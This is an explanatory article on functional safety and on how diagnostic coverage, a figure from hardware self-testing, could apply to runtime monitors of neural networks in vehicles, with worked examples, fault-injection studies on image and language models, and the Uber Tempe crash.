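# Runtime monitors for neural networks and the idea of diagnostic coverage

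## Functional safety and monitors for neural networks

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with machines whose safety depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Engineers build self-tests into these systems and rate each test by its diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures it detects. Cars, drones and industrial robots now rely on neural networks to recognise their surroundings, and designers often add a runtime monitor, a second component that raises an alarm when the network goes wrong. The monitor serves roughly the same purpose as a self-test in a circuit. It would be convenient if diagnostic coverage could describe both, but it is far from obvious that it can.

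For example, a car with a forward camera may use a neural network to turn each image into a list of obstacles with their positions. The driving software then plans a path around them. The network is the monitored model, and a monitor runs beside it and can trigger the brakes.

### Hazards, failures and safe states

Most of the field's terms come from IEC 61508, an international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2023) applies its definitions to AI. Harm means injury to people or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving car, and a hazardous event is an event that may end in harm, such as the car driving on towards a pedestrian. A safety function reaches or maintains a safe state for one hazardous event. In this example, the safety function is emergency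 braking and the safe state is a car at rest, although a car stopped in the fast lane of a motorway could still be hit from behind.

A failure is the end of a unit's ability to perform a required function. IEC 61508 separates dangerous failures from safe ones, as Iddir explains in *Probability of failure on demand of safety instrumented function* (2015): a dangerous failure can put the safety system into a dangerous state or stop it from performing its function. More simply, it can lead to harm if nothing intervenes. Often the direction of an error decides the matter. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous*, a post by a functional safety engineer, gives the example of a toxic gas meter with one bit stuck at zero. The meter reads one percentage point low, so a shutdown becomes less likely when people need it, and the failure is dangerous. An equal error upwards makes a shutdown more likely, which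 is roughly what IEC 61508 has meant by a safe failure since 2010. (ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, stays closer to the 1998 wording, so a failure can be safe under one standard and not under the other.)

For the camera network, a pedestrian missing from the list of obstacles is a dangerous failure. A phantom pedestrian seems to be a safe failure under the 2010 wording because it makes the car stop, even though a vehicle following closely could then hit the car.

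The ILO Encyclopaedia distinguishes random hardware failures, which result from wear and tear and occur at unpredictable times, from systematic failures, which result from errors in specification or design. Alpha particles and neutrons can also cause random failures in chips by corrupting stored data. Engineers can estimate how often these strikes happen, though not when the next one will occur, and the chip maker Infineon includes them in a chip's failure rate.

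Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or the procedures removes them. Software bugs are one such cause. According to a standards note in IADC Lexicon's *Random Failure*, the bug is present from the start and the failure occurs when input data activate it. As software took over safety functions, the field shifted its attention from random failures to systematic ones. A camera network that misses pedestrians at dusk because it was trained on few images of them has a systematic fault. Its misses may look random on the road because dusk and pedestrians coincide irregularly, but the same image produces the same miss every time.

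### Safety integrity levels

How reliable a safety function must be depends on how much it has to reduce risk. Engineers estimate the risk without the function and compare it with the risk they consider tolerable. The gap between the two determines the safety integrity level (SIL). IEC 61508 defines four levels, and each allows a tenth as many dangerous failures as the level below it.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) | Probability of dangerous failure per demand (rare use) |
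|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

Which column applies depends on how often the equipment calls on the safety function. PR electronics, an instrument maker, sets the boundary at one demand a year. A monitor that guards against the mistakes of a camera network will almost certainly face more than that, so the per-hour column applies. The border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, 10⁻⁷ per hour, means one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years of non-stop driving. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day would average one such failure every hundred days.

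A level applies to a whole safety function, so "a SIL 3 network" is imprecise. The bands in the table are based on a probabilistic analysis of hardware. The standard addresses systematic failures by prescribing development methods, which are stricter at higher levels. A system must satisfy both sets of requirements to reach its level. Carmakers use a separate scale from ISO 26262, which likewise uses failure rates for hardware and prescribed methods for design.

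### Operational design domain

An operational design domain is the set of conditions that a driving system is designed to work in. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) lists weather, geography, time of day and road features among these conditions.

In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, Uber had limited the car's operating domain to mapped routes (in this case an 11.2-mile loop) and speeds of at most 45 miles per hour. The domain excluded highways and heavy rain or snow but allowed any lighting. The software enforced the map by refusing to engage off the route, while the human operator was responsible for the weather limits. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers a much narrower case, automated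 valet parking, and caps the speed at 30 km/h.

The boundary of an operating domain is useful only if the car can detect when it has crossed it. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* therefore asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely inside the stated conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control to a driver. However, the camera network can fail well inside the domain, for example by missing a pedestrian on a clear day, and it may still work well outside it, for example in a little snow.

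### Why a neural network resists verification

To guard against systematic failures in ordinary software, engineers specify what the program must do, divide this into smaller requirements, and check the code against them by review, testing and sometimes proof. The camera network would be required to report a pedestrian whenever one is in the image, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is why engineers train a network instead. ISO/IEC describe machine learning as less specification-driven and more dependent on data than other development, and they list the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verification. A reviewer cannot trace the network's weights back to requirements. If the training data leave out an important case, the model is wrong about it, and engineers have no specification that would help them notice.

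Functional safety standards are only now starting to address machine learning. According to *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025), conventional standards have failed to address the peculiarities of machine-learned software. Some standards forbid AI outright. The draft third edition of the definitions in IEC 61508, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), adds terms for classes of AI software and for diagnostic functions.

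Methods exist for mathematically verifying trained networks, but according to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), they are currently limited by scale and by the narrow range of properties that engineers can express. For example, engineers can try to prove that slightly brighter pixels leave the output unchanged, but they can't express "finds every pedestrian" as a property of that kind.

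Exhaustive testing is another option for some networks. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes testing a network with discretised inputs on every allowed input, comparing each output with a formal ground truth, and making a correction wherever the two disagree. This provides a completeness argument, but it only works if the number of possible inputs is manageable and the correct output for each is known. A 100-by-100-pixel greyscale image with 256 shades has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible values, and street scenes have no formal ground truth.

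Engineers monitor neural networks while they run. *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception* (Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner, 2025) argues for this on practical grounds, because testing cannot cover every edge case, retraining a deployed network after each new failure is impractical, and an external monitor does not change the network or affect any certification it has. The paper does not propose monitors as a replacement for testing before deployment.

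Another advantage of a monitor is that engineers may be able to verify it even when they cannot verify the network. Recognising a pedestrian takes a network, but a few lines of code can check whether the distance to the nearest radar echo is shorter than the braking distance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime safety envelopes because they concentrate formal reasoning on the conditions for safe operation. The paper also notes that such a monitor is valid only if the quantities it reads represent the world correctly. The advantage largely disappears when the monitor is itself a learned model, as many are.

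### Four places to read from

The monitor in the car can check the network's inputs and flag an image that is foggy, too dark, or unlike the training images. It can also check the network's internal values. In one method that Schotschneider and colleagues describe, the monitor stores the range of values that each neuron in a hidden layer took during training, and flags any image that pushes a neuron outside its range. The monitor can check the outputs for low confidence, or for a pedestrian who is there in one frame and gone in the next. It can also check the physical situation without using the network, for instance with a radar that measures the distance to the object ahead.

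None of these approaches is enough alone. Schotschneider and colleagues find that input monitors catch obvious anomalies but struggle with subtler ones, such as rare environmental conditions. Monitoring internal values reveals more about the cause of an error but often takes a lot of computation. Outputs are easy to read, but networks tend to produce confident wrong answers in unfamiliar scenes, so a low-confidence alarm tends to miss these errors. A radar works independently of the network, so it can do little to determine whether an object ahead is a person or a sheet of metal.

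An unusual image or neuron activation suggests that the network may be wrong, whereas a shrinking gap ahead of the car indicates danger whatever the network outputs. Monitors of inputs, internal values and outputs also usually depend on the same camera as the network, so glare that hides a pedestrian from the network can also keep the monitor from detecting the error. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that a single cause defeats several safeguards.

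### From failure to safe state

A monitor's alarm protects people only if it leads to a protective action. If the network misses a pedestrian, a signal that the monitor reads has to change, the monitor has to sample that signal and find it past a threshold, the alarm has to reach the brakes, and the brakes have to stop the car. This path from signal to protective action is the diagnostic channel, and a break anywhere along it has the same result as having no monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) therefore calls for designers to state, for every condition they monitor, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, and the response and its deadline. Its list of ways monitors fail includes stale information and wrong thresholds.

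The monitor's deadline depends on the car's speed and stopping distance. If a car travels at 54 km/h, or 15 metres per second, the network might miss a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead. At speed *v* and deceleration *a*, a car needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop, which is about 16 metres under hard braking at 7 m/s². The brakes must therefore take effect within the first 24 metres, or 1.6 seconds. If the monitor checks ten frames a second and needs five suspicious ones in a row to raise an alarm, detection takes half a second. If the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to build up force, 0.8 seconds remain for everything else. At 90 km/h the stopping distance is about 45 metres, so even an instant alarm could only make the collision less severe.

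ISO 26262 defines the fault tolerant time interval as the shortest time from a fault to a possible hazardous event. The combined time for detection and reaction has to fit within this interval, as Texas Instruments explains for its microcontrollers. Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, observe that engineers can record the moment of a fault definitively but place the start of the hazardous event by subjective judgement. In the example of a car approaching a pedestrian, an engineer who places the hazardous event at impact gets an interval of 2.7 seconds, while one who places it at the last moment when braking can still prevent the collision gets 1.6 seconds. Brakes that engage after two seconds meet the 2.7-second limit, but the car still hits the pedestrian at about 33 km/h.

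### Missed failures and false alarms

A monitor errs when it misses a network failure or raises a false alarm by rejecting a correct output. Diagnostic coverage reflects only the missed failures, so a monitor that brakes on every frame has perfect coverage even though the car cannot drive.

Even a small false alarm rate is a problem because correct outputs are so common. Ten frames a second is 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that rejects one correct output in a thousand raises 36 false alarms per hour of driving, each of which could cause a rear-end collision. Waiting for several suspicious frames in a row reduces the number of false alarms but adds the half-second delay described above.

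Uber's engineers faced this trade-off in the Tempe car. Their software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. When it detected an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second and alerted the human operator in the meantime. *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, in IEEE Spectrum, reports that the engineers added the delay to avoid extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, so the delay left 0.2 seconds. The operator began to brake after the car had hit Herzberg. A tally of detections would include this late one as a success, even though the delay used up most of the time in which braking could have reduced the force of the impact.

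Regulators test for both missed obstacles and false alarms. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) confirms a US rule that requires automatic emergency braking on all new light vehicles. The braking system has to prevent collisions in track tests at up to 100 km/h, and J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, notes that the rule also includes two false activation tests. One uses a steel trench plate, which road crews lay over holes and which radar can easily mistake for an obstacle. The EU's valet parking regulation also allows for false alarms. A car may continue its trip if it only appears to have left its domain, for example because of a brief positioning error, and then confirms that it is still inside.

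## Diagnostic coverage for hardware faults

For the physical parts of a safety system, engineers have a standard way to count missed failures. They write λ for a failure rate and divide the rate of dangerous failures, λD, into a part that the diagnostic tests detect, λDD, and a part that they miss, λDU. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the detected part divided by the whole, summed over all the ways in which the equipment can fail dangerously:

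DC = ΣλDD / ΣλD

The remainder, λD × (1 − DC), is the rate of undetected dangerous failures. IEC 61508, as reproduced in Schneider Electric's glossary entry *diagnostic coverage*, describes diagnostic coverage as the fraction by which automatic tests reduce the probability of dangerous hardware failures.

Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019), in *Functional safety of machine controls*, explain how the machinery standard EN ISO 13849-1 sorts diagnostic coverage into four bands. Coverage below 60% counts as none, 60% to 90% is low, 90% to 99% is medium, and 99% or more is high. The uneven spacing makes more sense in terms of the failures a test misses, which are four in ten at 60%, one in ten at 90%, and one in a hundred at 99%.

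### A worked example

Suppose a controller has three dangerous failure modes, and a different test looks for each.

| Failure mode | Failures per billion hours | Share detected | Detected | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted memory | 500 | 99% | 495 | 5 |
| Processor error | 300 | 90% | 270 | 30 |
| Drifting supply voltage | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| Total | 1,000 | 88.5% | 885 | 115 |

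The plain average of the three percentages is 83%, but the coverage is higher because the best test happens to be the one for the most common failure. Most of the remaining risk comes from the rarest failure mode, which accounts for 80 of the 115 undetected failures. Raising the voltage test from 60% to 90% would reduce undetected failures to 55, while a perfect memory test would catch only five more failures.

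If nothing else could defeat the safety function, the 115 failures per billion hours that the tests miss would give it a failure rate of 1.15 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, slightly too high for SIL 3. Without any tests, the rate would be 10⁻⁶ per hour, the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. The simplified method in the machinery standard is more conservative because it uses only the lower edge of each coverage band. It treats 88.5% coverage as 60%, as though the tests missed 400 failures per billion hours.

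A coverage figure means little without the failure rate, because coverage is a ratio and can fall even when the equipment becomes more reliable. If the designer replaces the memory with a part that fails 100 times per billion hours instead of 500, undetected failures fall slightly, from 115 to 111, but coverage drops from 88.5% to 81.5%. Hauke and colleagues warn of paradoxes of this kind in the banded scheme.

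### Spare computers and uncovered faults

The idea is older than the standards. In 1969, Bouricius and colleagues at IBM modelled computers that recover from a fault by switching in a spare module. They represented the success or failure of this recovery with a single parameter, the coverage factor. Bobbio's *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems* (1990), a survey of the field, defines this factor as the probability of surviving a failure without irreparable damage, and credits the IBM group with showing how strongly it affects reliability. The coverage factor is broader than diagnostic coverage because it includes recovery after detection, which the later formula assumes.

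Arnold (1973), in *The Concept of Coverage and Its Effect on the Reliability Model*, studied duplicated systems with repair. In principle, such a system stops only after two faults, but some single faults generally stop it too. Arnold showed that even a small number of such single faults can severely reduce the mean time to failure of an otherwise highly reliable system.

A rough calculation shows how much undetected failures can shorten the time to an outage in a redundant system. If two identical units each fail once in 10,000 hours on average, a failure occurs about every 5,000 hours. If repair takes ten hours and the system always detects the failure and switches over, service stops only when the surviving unit fails during the repair, which has a chance of about one in a thousand. The mean time to an outage is then about five million hours, or 570 years. If one failure in a hundred goes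 undetected and stops the service at once, the chance that a given failure causes an outage rises to about eleven in a thousand, and the mean time falls to roughly 455,000 hours, or 52 years. Faster repair would barely help, since even instant repair gives only 500,000 hours.

When a test finds an error that may be temporary, the system can either retry or take the part out of service. Dugan and Trivedi (1989) found in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems* that retrying can make the system less reliable unless detection is nearly perfect. The fault may still be there, and the next error it causes may escape the test.

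### Failure-mode analysis

Coverage figures usually come from a failure mode and effects analysis. IEC (1999) sets out the steps in an annex to the hardware part of IEC 61508. Engineers start from the circuit diagrams and list how each component can fail, such as by an open circuit or a short circuit. They work out how each failure would affect the safety function if no diagnostic tests were running, and classify it as safe or dangerous. Failure rates come from industry databases or, preferably, from records of the same application. The engineers then estimate what fraction of each component's dangerous failures the tests would detect, and divide the total rate of detected dangerous failures by the total rate of all dangerous failures.

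Typical tests include a checksum on memory, a comparison of two redundant signals, a pulse sent through a control path, and an alarm for sensor readings outside the possible range. For a resistor, a test may well detect every open or short circuit. A processor can fail in many more ways, so the standard's tables recommend a maximum coverage that engineers may claim for each technique. As a shortcut, the machinery standard lists common tests with estimated coverage values. Hauke and colleagues caution that the effectiveness of the same test can range from 0 to 99% depending on the application, so a designer who takes a figure from the list still has to check that it fits the application.

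### Fault injection

The fraction of faults detected is often the least certain number in the analysis, and engineers can check it by causing faults on purpose. IEC allows engineers to calculate coverage from simulated faults as an alternative, using computer models that may represent individual transistors.

*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes how to estimate coverage from such experiments. Each experiment combines a fault with a workload, because a corrupted memory cell has no effect until a program reads it. Engineers draw both at random from the faults and workloads they expect in operation, inject the fault, and record whether the system responds and how long it takes. If *N* of *n* injected faults have triggered an alarm by time *t*, the estimated coverage at that time is *N*/*n*.

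Coverage in this sense grows with time. A fault that has raised no alarm when the experiment ends might have raised one later, so the experiment tends to underestimate eventual coverage. For a protective system, however, the coverage that matters is the coverage reached by the deadline. If 95% of faults eventually raise an alarm but only 70% do so while the brakes can still prevent a collision, the useful figure is 70%.

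Fault injection also gives only a conditional probability, the chance of detecting a fault once it has occurred. Arlat and colleagues stress that engineers must combine this probability with the rates at which faults occur. In the example above, injecting the three failure modes equally often would give a coverage estimate of 83% instead of 88.5%.

### What the number takes for granted

The calculation includes only the failure modes that someone has listed. A dangerous mode missing from the list is left out of both the top and the bottom of the fraction, so it doesn't lower the calculated coverage. If the controller had a fourth, unlisted failure mode with a rate of 200 and no test, its true coverage would be 74%, but the calculated coverage would still be 88.5%.

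The calculation also needs a failure rate for each failure mode. Engineers can get this rate from field data for worn or irradiated components. Design errors, however, cause systematic failures, and IEC acknowledges in its draft third edition that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified". The annex heading reflects this limit, changing from the coverage of "a subsystem" in 1999 to that of "a hardware element" in the draft.

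The mix of failures must also stay roughly the same. Suppose the controller moves to a hotter cabinet, where the supply voltage drifts three times as often. The tests are as good as before, but coverage falls from 88.5% to about 80%, and undetected failures rise from 115 to 275 per billion hours.

Once a test detects a fault, the system must reach a safe state in time. IEC's calculation assumes that the system operates safely after a test has found the fault. For a machine with a single control channel, Hauke and colleagues give the example of a test that finds the normal shut-off element has failed, in which case the machine needs a second one to stop it. The test must also run often enough. For single-channel machines, a hundred tests per demand on the safety function is considered sufficient, and at 25 the probability of failure rises by at most about 10%. With fewer than 25, whether the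 test helps depends mostly on when it happens to run relative to the demand. Tests that rely on people are weaker still, since operators under time pressure skip them.

The diagnostic must also work, because a broken test raises no alarms, just like a working test on a healthy machine. Under the machinery standard, test equipment should not fail before the parts it monitors. However, the standard's simplified method lets the test channel of a single-channel machine have up to twice the dangerous failure rate of the channel it checks, on the view that spending much more on the test than on the safety function is inefficient.

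### Bit flips in a neural network

The chips that run a neural network fit this scheme about as well as other chips do. The faults are physical, and engineers can estimate their rates and list the places where a bit might flip, although there are a great many. Deciding which flips are dangerous is harder. A crash is easy to notice, but a flip can also cause silent data corruption, in which the hardware delivers a wrong result without any error signal.

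Most bit flips do no harm, because of how computers store numbers. A standard 32-bit number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits that set its magnitude, and 23 bits for the digits. If a weight is 0.05, flipping its last digit bit changes it by less than one part in ten million, but flipping its top exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 1.7 × 10³⁷. A value that large drowns out everything it is added to in the following layers.

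A monitor that flags neurons outside their normal range can detect corrupted values as well as unusual images. It needs only one limit for each layer, so it takes little computation. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how well such activation limits work in three image classifiers, ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. They flipped one random bit per image, in ten rounds of 10,000 injections, and did this separately for stored weights and for the intermediate values computed for each image.

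Only 1.3% to 2.4% of the flips turned a correct classification into a wrong one. The limits detected 98.9% to 99.7% of these harmful flips in weights and 99.4% to 100% of those in intermediate values. Both ranges are within or very close to the machinery standard's band for high coverage. Coverage is this high mostly because the weights cluster around zero, so their top exponent bit is always 0 and flipping it produces an enormous value. More than 99% of the harmful flips in weights hit that bit.

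The limits raised no false alarms on the test images without injected faults. For faults in the intermediate values of VGG-16, about 18% of the alarms were for bit flips that left the classification correct. An engineer might not mind these alarms, since a real fault had occurred each time.

Only some misclassifications are dangerous. Geissler and colleagues also tested a network that classifies road users in traffic camera images, and counted a misclassification as critical only if it made the road user look less vulnerable, for instance by labeling a pedestrian as background. In the unprotected network, faults in intermediate values caused a larger proportion of critical misclassifications than faults in weights, because they tended to make the network classify objects as background. Limits that reset excessive values reduced critical and harmless misclassifications about equally. If they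 had mainly prevented harmless ones, a count of all misclassifications would have overstated the coverage.

A raw detection rate can also understate diagnostic coverage. *LM-Fix* (2025), which presents a method for detecting flipped bits in language model weights, reports that the few flips the method missed were mostly in the least significant bits and had no meaningful effect on how well the models predicted text. These misses lower the detection rate, but diagnostic coverage excludes them because they are not dangerous failures.

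### Lower figures for language models

Activation limits transfer less well to language models. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *FT2*, ran more than 11 million fault injections on seven such models. Each experiment corrupted one value while the model computed an answer, and the corruption counted as harmful if it made the answer wrong in meaning, not if it only changed the wording. Without protection, 0.92% to 3.03% of single-bit faults were harmful. Earlier activation limits, developed for image networks, still let harmful corruptions through in 2.08% of experiments on average, partly because they left critical layers unguarded.

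Sun and colleagues' method guards a layer if its output reaches the next linear layer without a scaling or activation step that could shrink a corrupted value. It sets limits from the values computed for the first token (a word or part of a word) of each answer and applies them to the remaining tokens. The method reduced harmful corruptions by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time. IEC 61508 defines coverage as the fractional decrease in dangerous failures, so this result is comparable to coverage of about 93%, which is in the medium band. In one test, which flipped exponent bits while Llama2-7B solved school mathematics problems, 1.25% of faults were harmful with the best earlier method and 0.19% with the new one.

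Stored limits can make a model less accurate if they come from text other than its training data, and taking limits from the answer itself avoids this problem. An engineer may have to use other text because language model developers often don't release their training data. Sun and colleagues tested limits derived this way on 50 questions that one model had answered correctly. Without any injected faults, the share of correct answers dropped by 1.09% to 1.81% because the limits cut off large values that the model needed. Sun and colleagues compare this loss with the 0.92% to 3.03% of faults that do harm, but this makes the limits look better than they are. Faults do harm only when they occur, whereas badly chosen limits affect every answer. If a fault occurred in one answer in a million, then among 100 million answers the limits could prevent about three wrong ones at best and would cause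 more than a million.

Monitoring activation size can miss some faults because they never produce a large value. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults during language model training, when a corrupted value can enter the weights and stay there. The most lasting damage came from faults in the queries and keys, which a model uses to decide which earlier words to attend to. A later step converts the resulting scores into proportions between 0 and 1, so even a large corruption looks normal downstream. The model attends to the wrong words and learns from the result, but its training error changes only modestly.

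Xia and colleagues therefore compute the queries and keys twice and compare the results, and use a size check for the other forward computations. These checks caught 71% of the injected forward-pass faults in one model and 63% in another, but only about 41% to 43% when each fault corrupted few values. They raised one false alarm in 1,628 training steps. The detection rates include any faults that would have faded by themselves, so they may understate the coverage of harmful ones. They are still far below the 99% that Geissler and colleagues measured, largely because the two groups injected different faults in different places.

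### What the injections leave out

A large model has too many possible fault sites to test them all (billions or even trillions, according to Sun and colleagues), so researchers inject faults into a sample of them. The sample has to be large because most faults are harmless. If 2% are harmful, 10,000 injections yield only about 200 cases from which to estimate coverage. Even if a check caught all 200, its true coverage could plausibly be as low as 98.5%. *TreeFI* (2026) concentrates injections on the stored values where a bit flip is likely to matter, and needs up to 72 times fewer injections for the same statistical precision.

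Most of the experiments above inject faults by changing numbers in software, which imitates a fault in memory or arithmetic. A fault in a chip's control logic can instead make the chip hang, waiting forever. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) mainly studies crashes and hangs, by simulating faults in the circuit description of a network that selects collisions for the Belle II particle physics experiment. It cites a review of 139 papers which found that researchers have mostly studied silent corruption, and that software-level injection cannot reproduce some crashes and hangs. A simple timer can detect a hang, but activation limits cannot, because the chip produces no value to check.

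*Safe-NEureka* (2026) includes both kinds of failure. It describes a neural network chip for satellites that can run computations redundantly and compare the results, and it reports 100,000 simulated faults for each scenario. Each fault had no effect, left a wrong result in memory, caused a hang, or was detected and corrected. The chip corrected every error it detected, so the assumption that detection leads to a safe state held in these simulations.

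All of these experiments measure harm against what the network would have produced on healthy hardware. Geissler and colleagues, for example, count a fault as harmful only if the network classifies the image correctly without it. A pedestrian whom the network misses even on healthy hardware is therefore left out of the calculation.

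## What diagnostic coverage means for a neural network

To count the pedestrian whom a healthy network misses, engineers need a definition of coverage that starts from the network's output instead of from a physical fault. The natural candidate is the probability that the monitor raises an alarm in time, given that the monitored model's output is dangerously wrong:

DC = P(alarm in time | dangerously wrong output)

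Diagnostic coverage for a neural network is the fraction of dangerous failures, counted over many hours of driving, that trigger a timely alarm. This is the same ratio as for hardware. A failure is dangerous if the network's wrong output can lead to harm when nothing intervenes. An alarm is timely if the protective action can still prevent that harm. In the earlier braking example, with its limit of 1.6 seconds, an alarm after 1.5 seconds counts as a miss because the brakes still need time to build up force.

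Engineers can't check every output of the network on the road, because the car doesn't have a correct answer to compare each one with. They have to measure coverage on labelled recordings or in simulation instead, and the result depends on which failures they include.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many published detection rates for monitors measure how well the monitor recognised unusual inputs, so they are not diagnostic coverage figures.

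| Category | What decides it | Example for the camera network | Does retraining change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the operational design domain | The stated operating conditions | Heavy snow, for a car limited to dry roads | No |
| Out-of-distribution | The training data | An overturned truck, if the training images show only upright ones | Only if the training data change |
| Outside the model scope | Whether this model's output is acceptable | Any image in which the network misses a pedestrian | Yes |
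| In-distribution error | Both the training data and the model's output | A pedestrian missed on an ordinary clear day | Yes |

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the scope of a model *f* as the set of inputs *x* for which *f*(*x*) equals the correct answer. A driving system would need some tolerance, since a box drawn three centimetres too far to the left is wrong by this definition but harmless. The scope depends on the network's weights, so retraining will probably change both the scope and the ideal monitor.

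Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call the model scope purely theoretical, because drawing its boundary would require knowing the correct answer for every possible input. On a labelled test set, however, it is easy to check whether each input falls inside the scope. The boundary of the training distribution is vaguer. Guérin and colleagues brightened test images until an image classifier's accuracy had dropped by about 13%, and it still classified more than 80% of them correctly. People can disagree about whether these images are out-of-distribution, but if a monitor rejected all of them, more than four in five of its alarms would be false.

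Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss the errors a network makes on ordinary ones. Guérin and colleagues tested two network architectures on three image datasets, each combined with nine kinds of unusual input, for a total of 54 scenarios. They knew which images were unusual, so they could simulate a detector that rejects exactly those. When the unusual images showed kinds of object that were absent from training, this detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. The share of missed errors was larger when the unusual images were altered versions of ordinary ones, for instance blurred or brightened. On real roads ordinary images far outnumber unusual ones, so the share could well be larger still.

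The operating domain and the training data don't always match. Dario and colleagues studied a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing, and specified a domain that limits the aircraft's position and angles. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images lay inside that domain, and they discarded the rest before training.

### Which errors count

If the camera network misses a pedestrian in one frame and finds them in the next, the error delays the car's response by only a tenth of a second. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) therefore tie danger to sequences of errors in a particular situation. Each of their "hazardous misperception patterns" consists of a driving scenario and a set of error sequences. In the scenario, such as waiting to turn left while another car approaches, some behaviour of the car would cause a crash. The error sequences,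 such as missing the oncoming car for several frames, would produce that behaviour. Engineers have to find these sequences by analysis and experiment.

This makes the episode the unit to count, and the detection rate per frame can be a very poor guide to coverage. Suppose the network misses a pedestrian for 20 frames in each of 100 dangerous episodes, and a monitor flags 400 of the 2,000 wrong frames, or 20%. If it flags every frame in 20 of the episodes and none in the others, its coverage is 20%. If it flags four frames in every episode and a single flag triggers the brakes, its coverage could be as high as 100%. But if the brakes wait for five suspicious frames in a row, as in the earlier example, four flags per episode are too few and coverage is zero.

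Some errors can last a long time without affecting the outcome, such as labelling a bus as a lorry or missing a parked car far from the planned path. In *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023) simulated 100 driving scenarios, each with at least one perception failure, such as a missing obstacle or a wrong speed estimate. Only 24 ended in a collision. By the definition above, failures in the other 76 don't belong in the coverage calculation, and an alarm for one of them is a false alarm.

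Antonante and colleagues built a monitor that makes this distinction. It compares the scene as the car perceives it with a plausible corrected scene, predicts how traffic will move in each, and raises an alarm if the car's plan is much riskier in the corrected one. The best version raised an alarm in 22 of the 24 collision scenarios and in 5 of the 76 harmless ones. A more conservative method, which assumes that all vehicles steer towards a collision, caught 23 of the 24 but raised alarms in about 70 of the harmless scenarios. The result of 22 somewhat overstates the monitor's performance, because the corrected scenes came from the simulator's true scene with a little noise added. In a real car, another component would first have to detect the perception failure and estimate the true scene.

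The alarms came 4.72 seconds before the collision on average, with a median of about three seconds. Neither figure is enough to tell how many came too late. For example, a useful alarm nine seconds before impact and a useless one half a second before it average 4.75 seconds.

Similar reasoning applies to networks that predict where other road users will go. Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022), in *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, built a monitor that calculates how much a wrong prediction worsens the car's plan and flags only the harmful ones. The timing of an error can matter as much as its size. In one experiment in *Not All Errors Matter* (2026), a simulated agent planned its route with a noisy estimate of the variable that determined which goal to head for. It succeeded in 197 of 240 episodes and walked into a hazard in 35. The outcome depended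 on whether the estimate was wrong when the agent had to choose. Whether an output is dangerous depends partly on the planner and the vehicle, so a new planner can change a monitor's coverage even if the network stays the same.

If the network detects a pedestrian in snow, although its training images contained no snow, it has not failed. The case is therefore left out of the coverage calculation, and an alarm from a monitor of the network's errors is false. This is so even if the network was merely lucky. If it is right on 80% of such images by luck, it is wrong on the other 20%, and the dangerous errors among those do count. A monitor of the operating domain enforces a rule instead. If the domain excludes snow, an alarm in snow is correct whatever the network outputs, and engineers can rate this monitor by how reliably it detects snow.

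A successful alarm is also hard to distinguish from a false one. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the log looks much the same in both cases. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and vehicles, notes that an alarm is not false just because the intervention prevented a failure, and that counting false alarms requires independent labels. In a simulator, engineers can replay the drive without the monitor and see whether the car crashes.

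### Which hardware premises survive

The hardware calculation assumed a complete list of failure modes, a rate for each, a working test, a safe state after detection, and a stable mix of failures.

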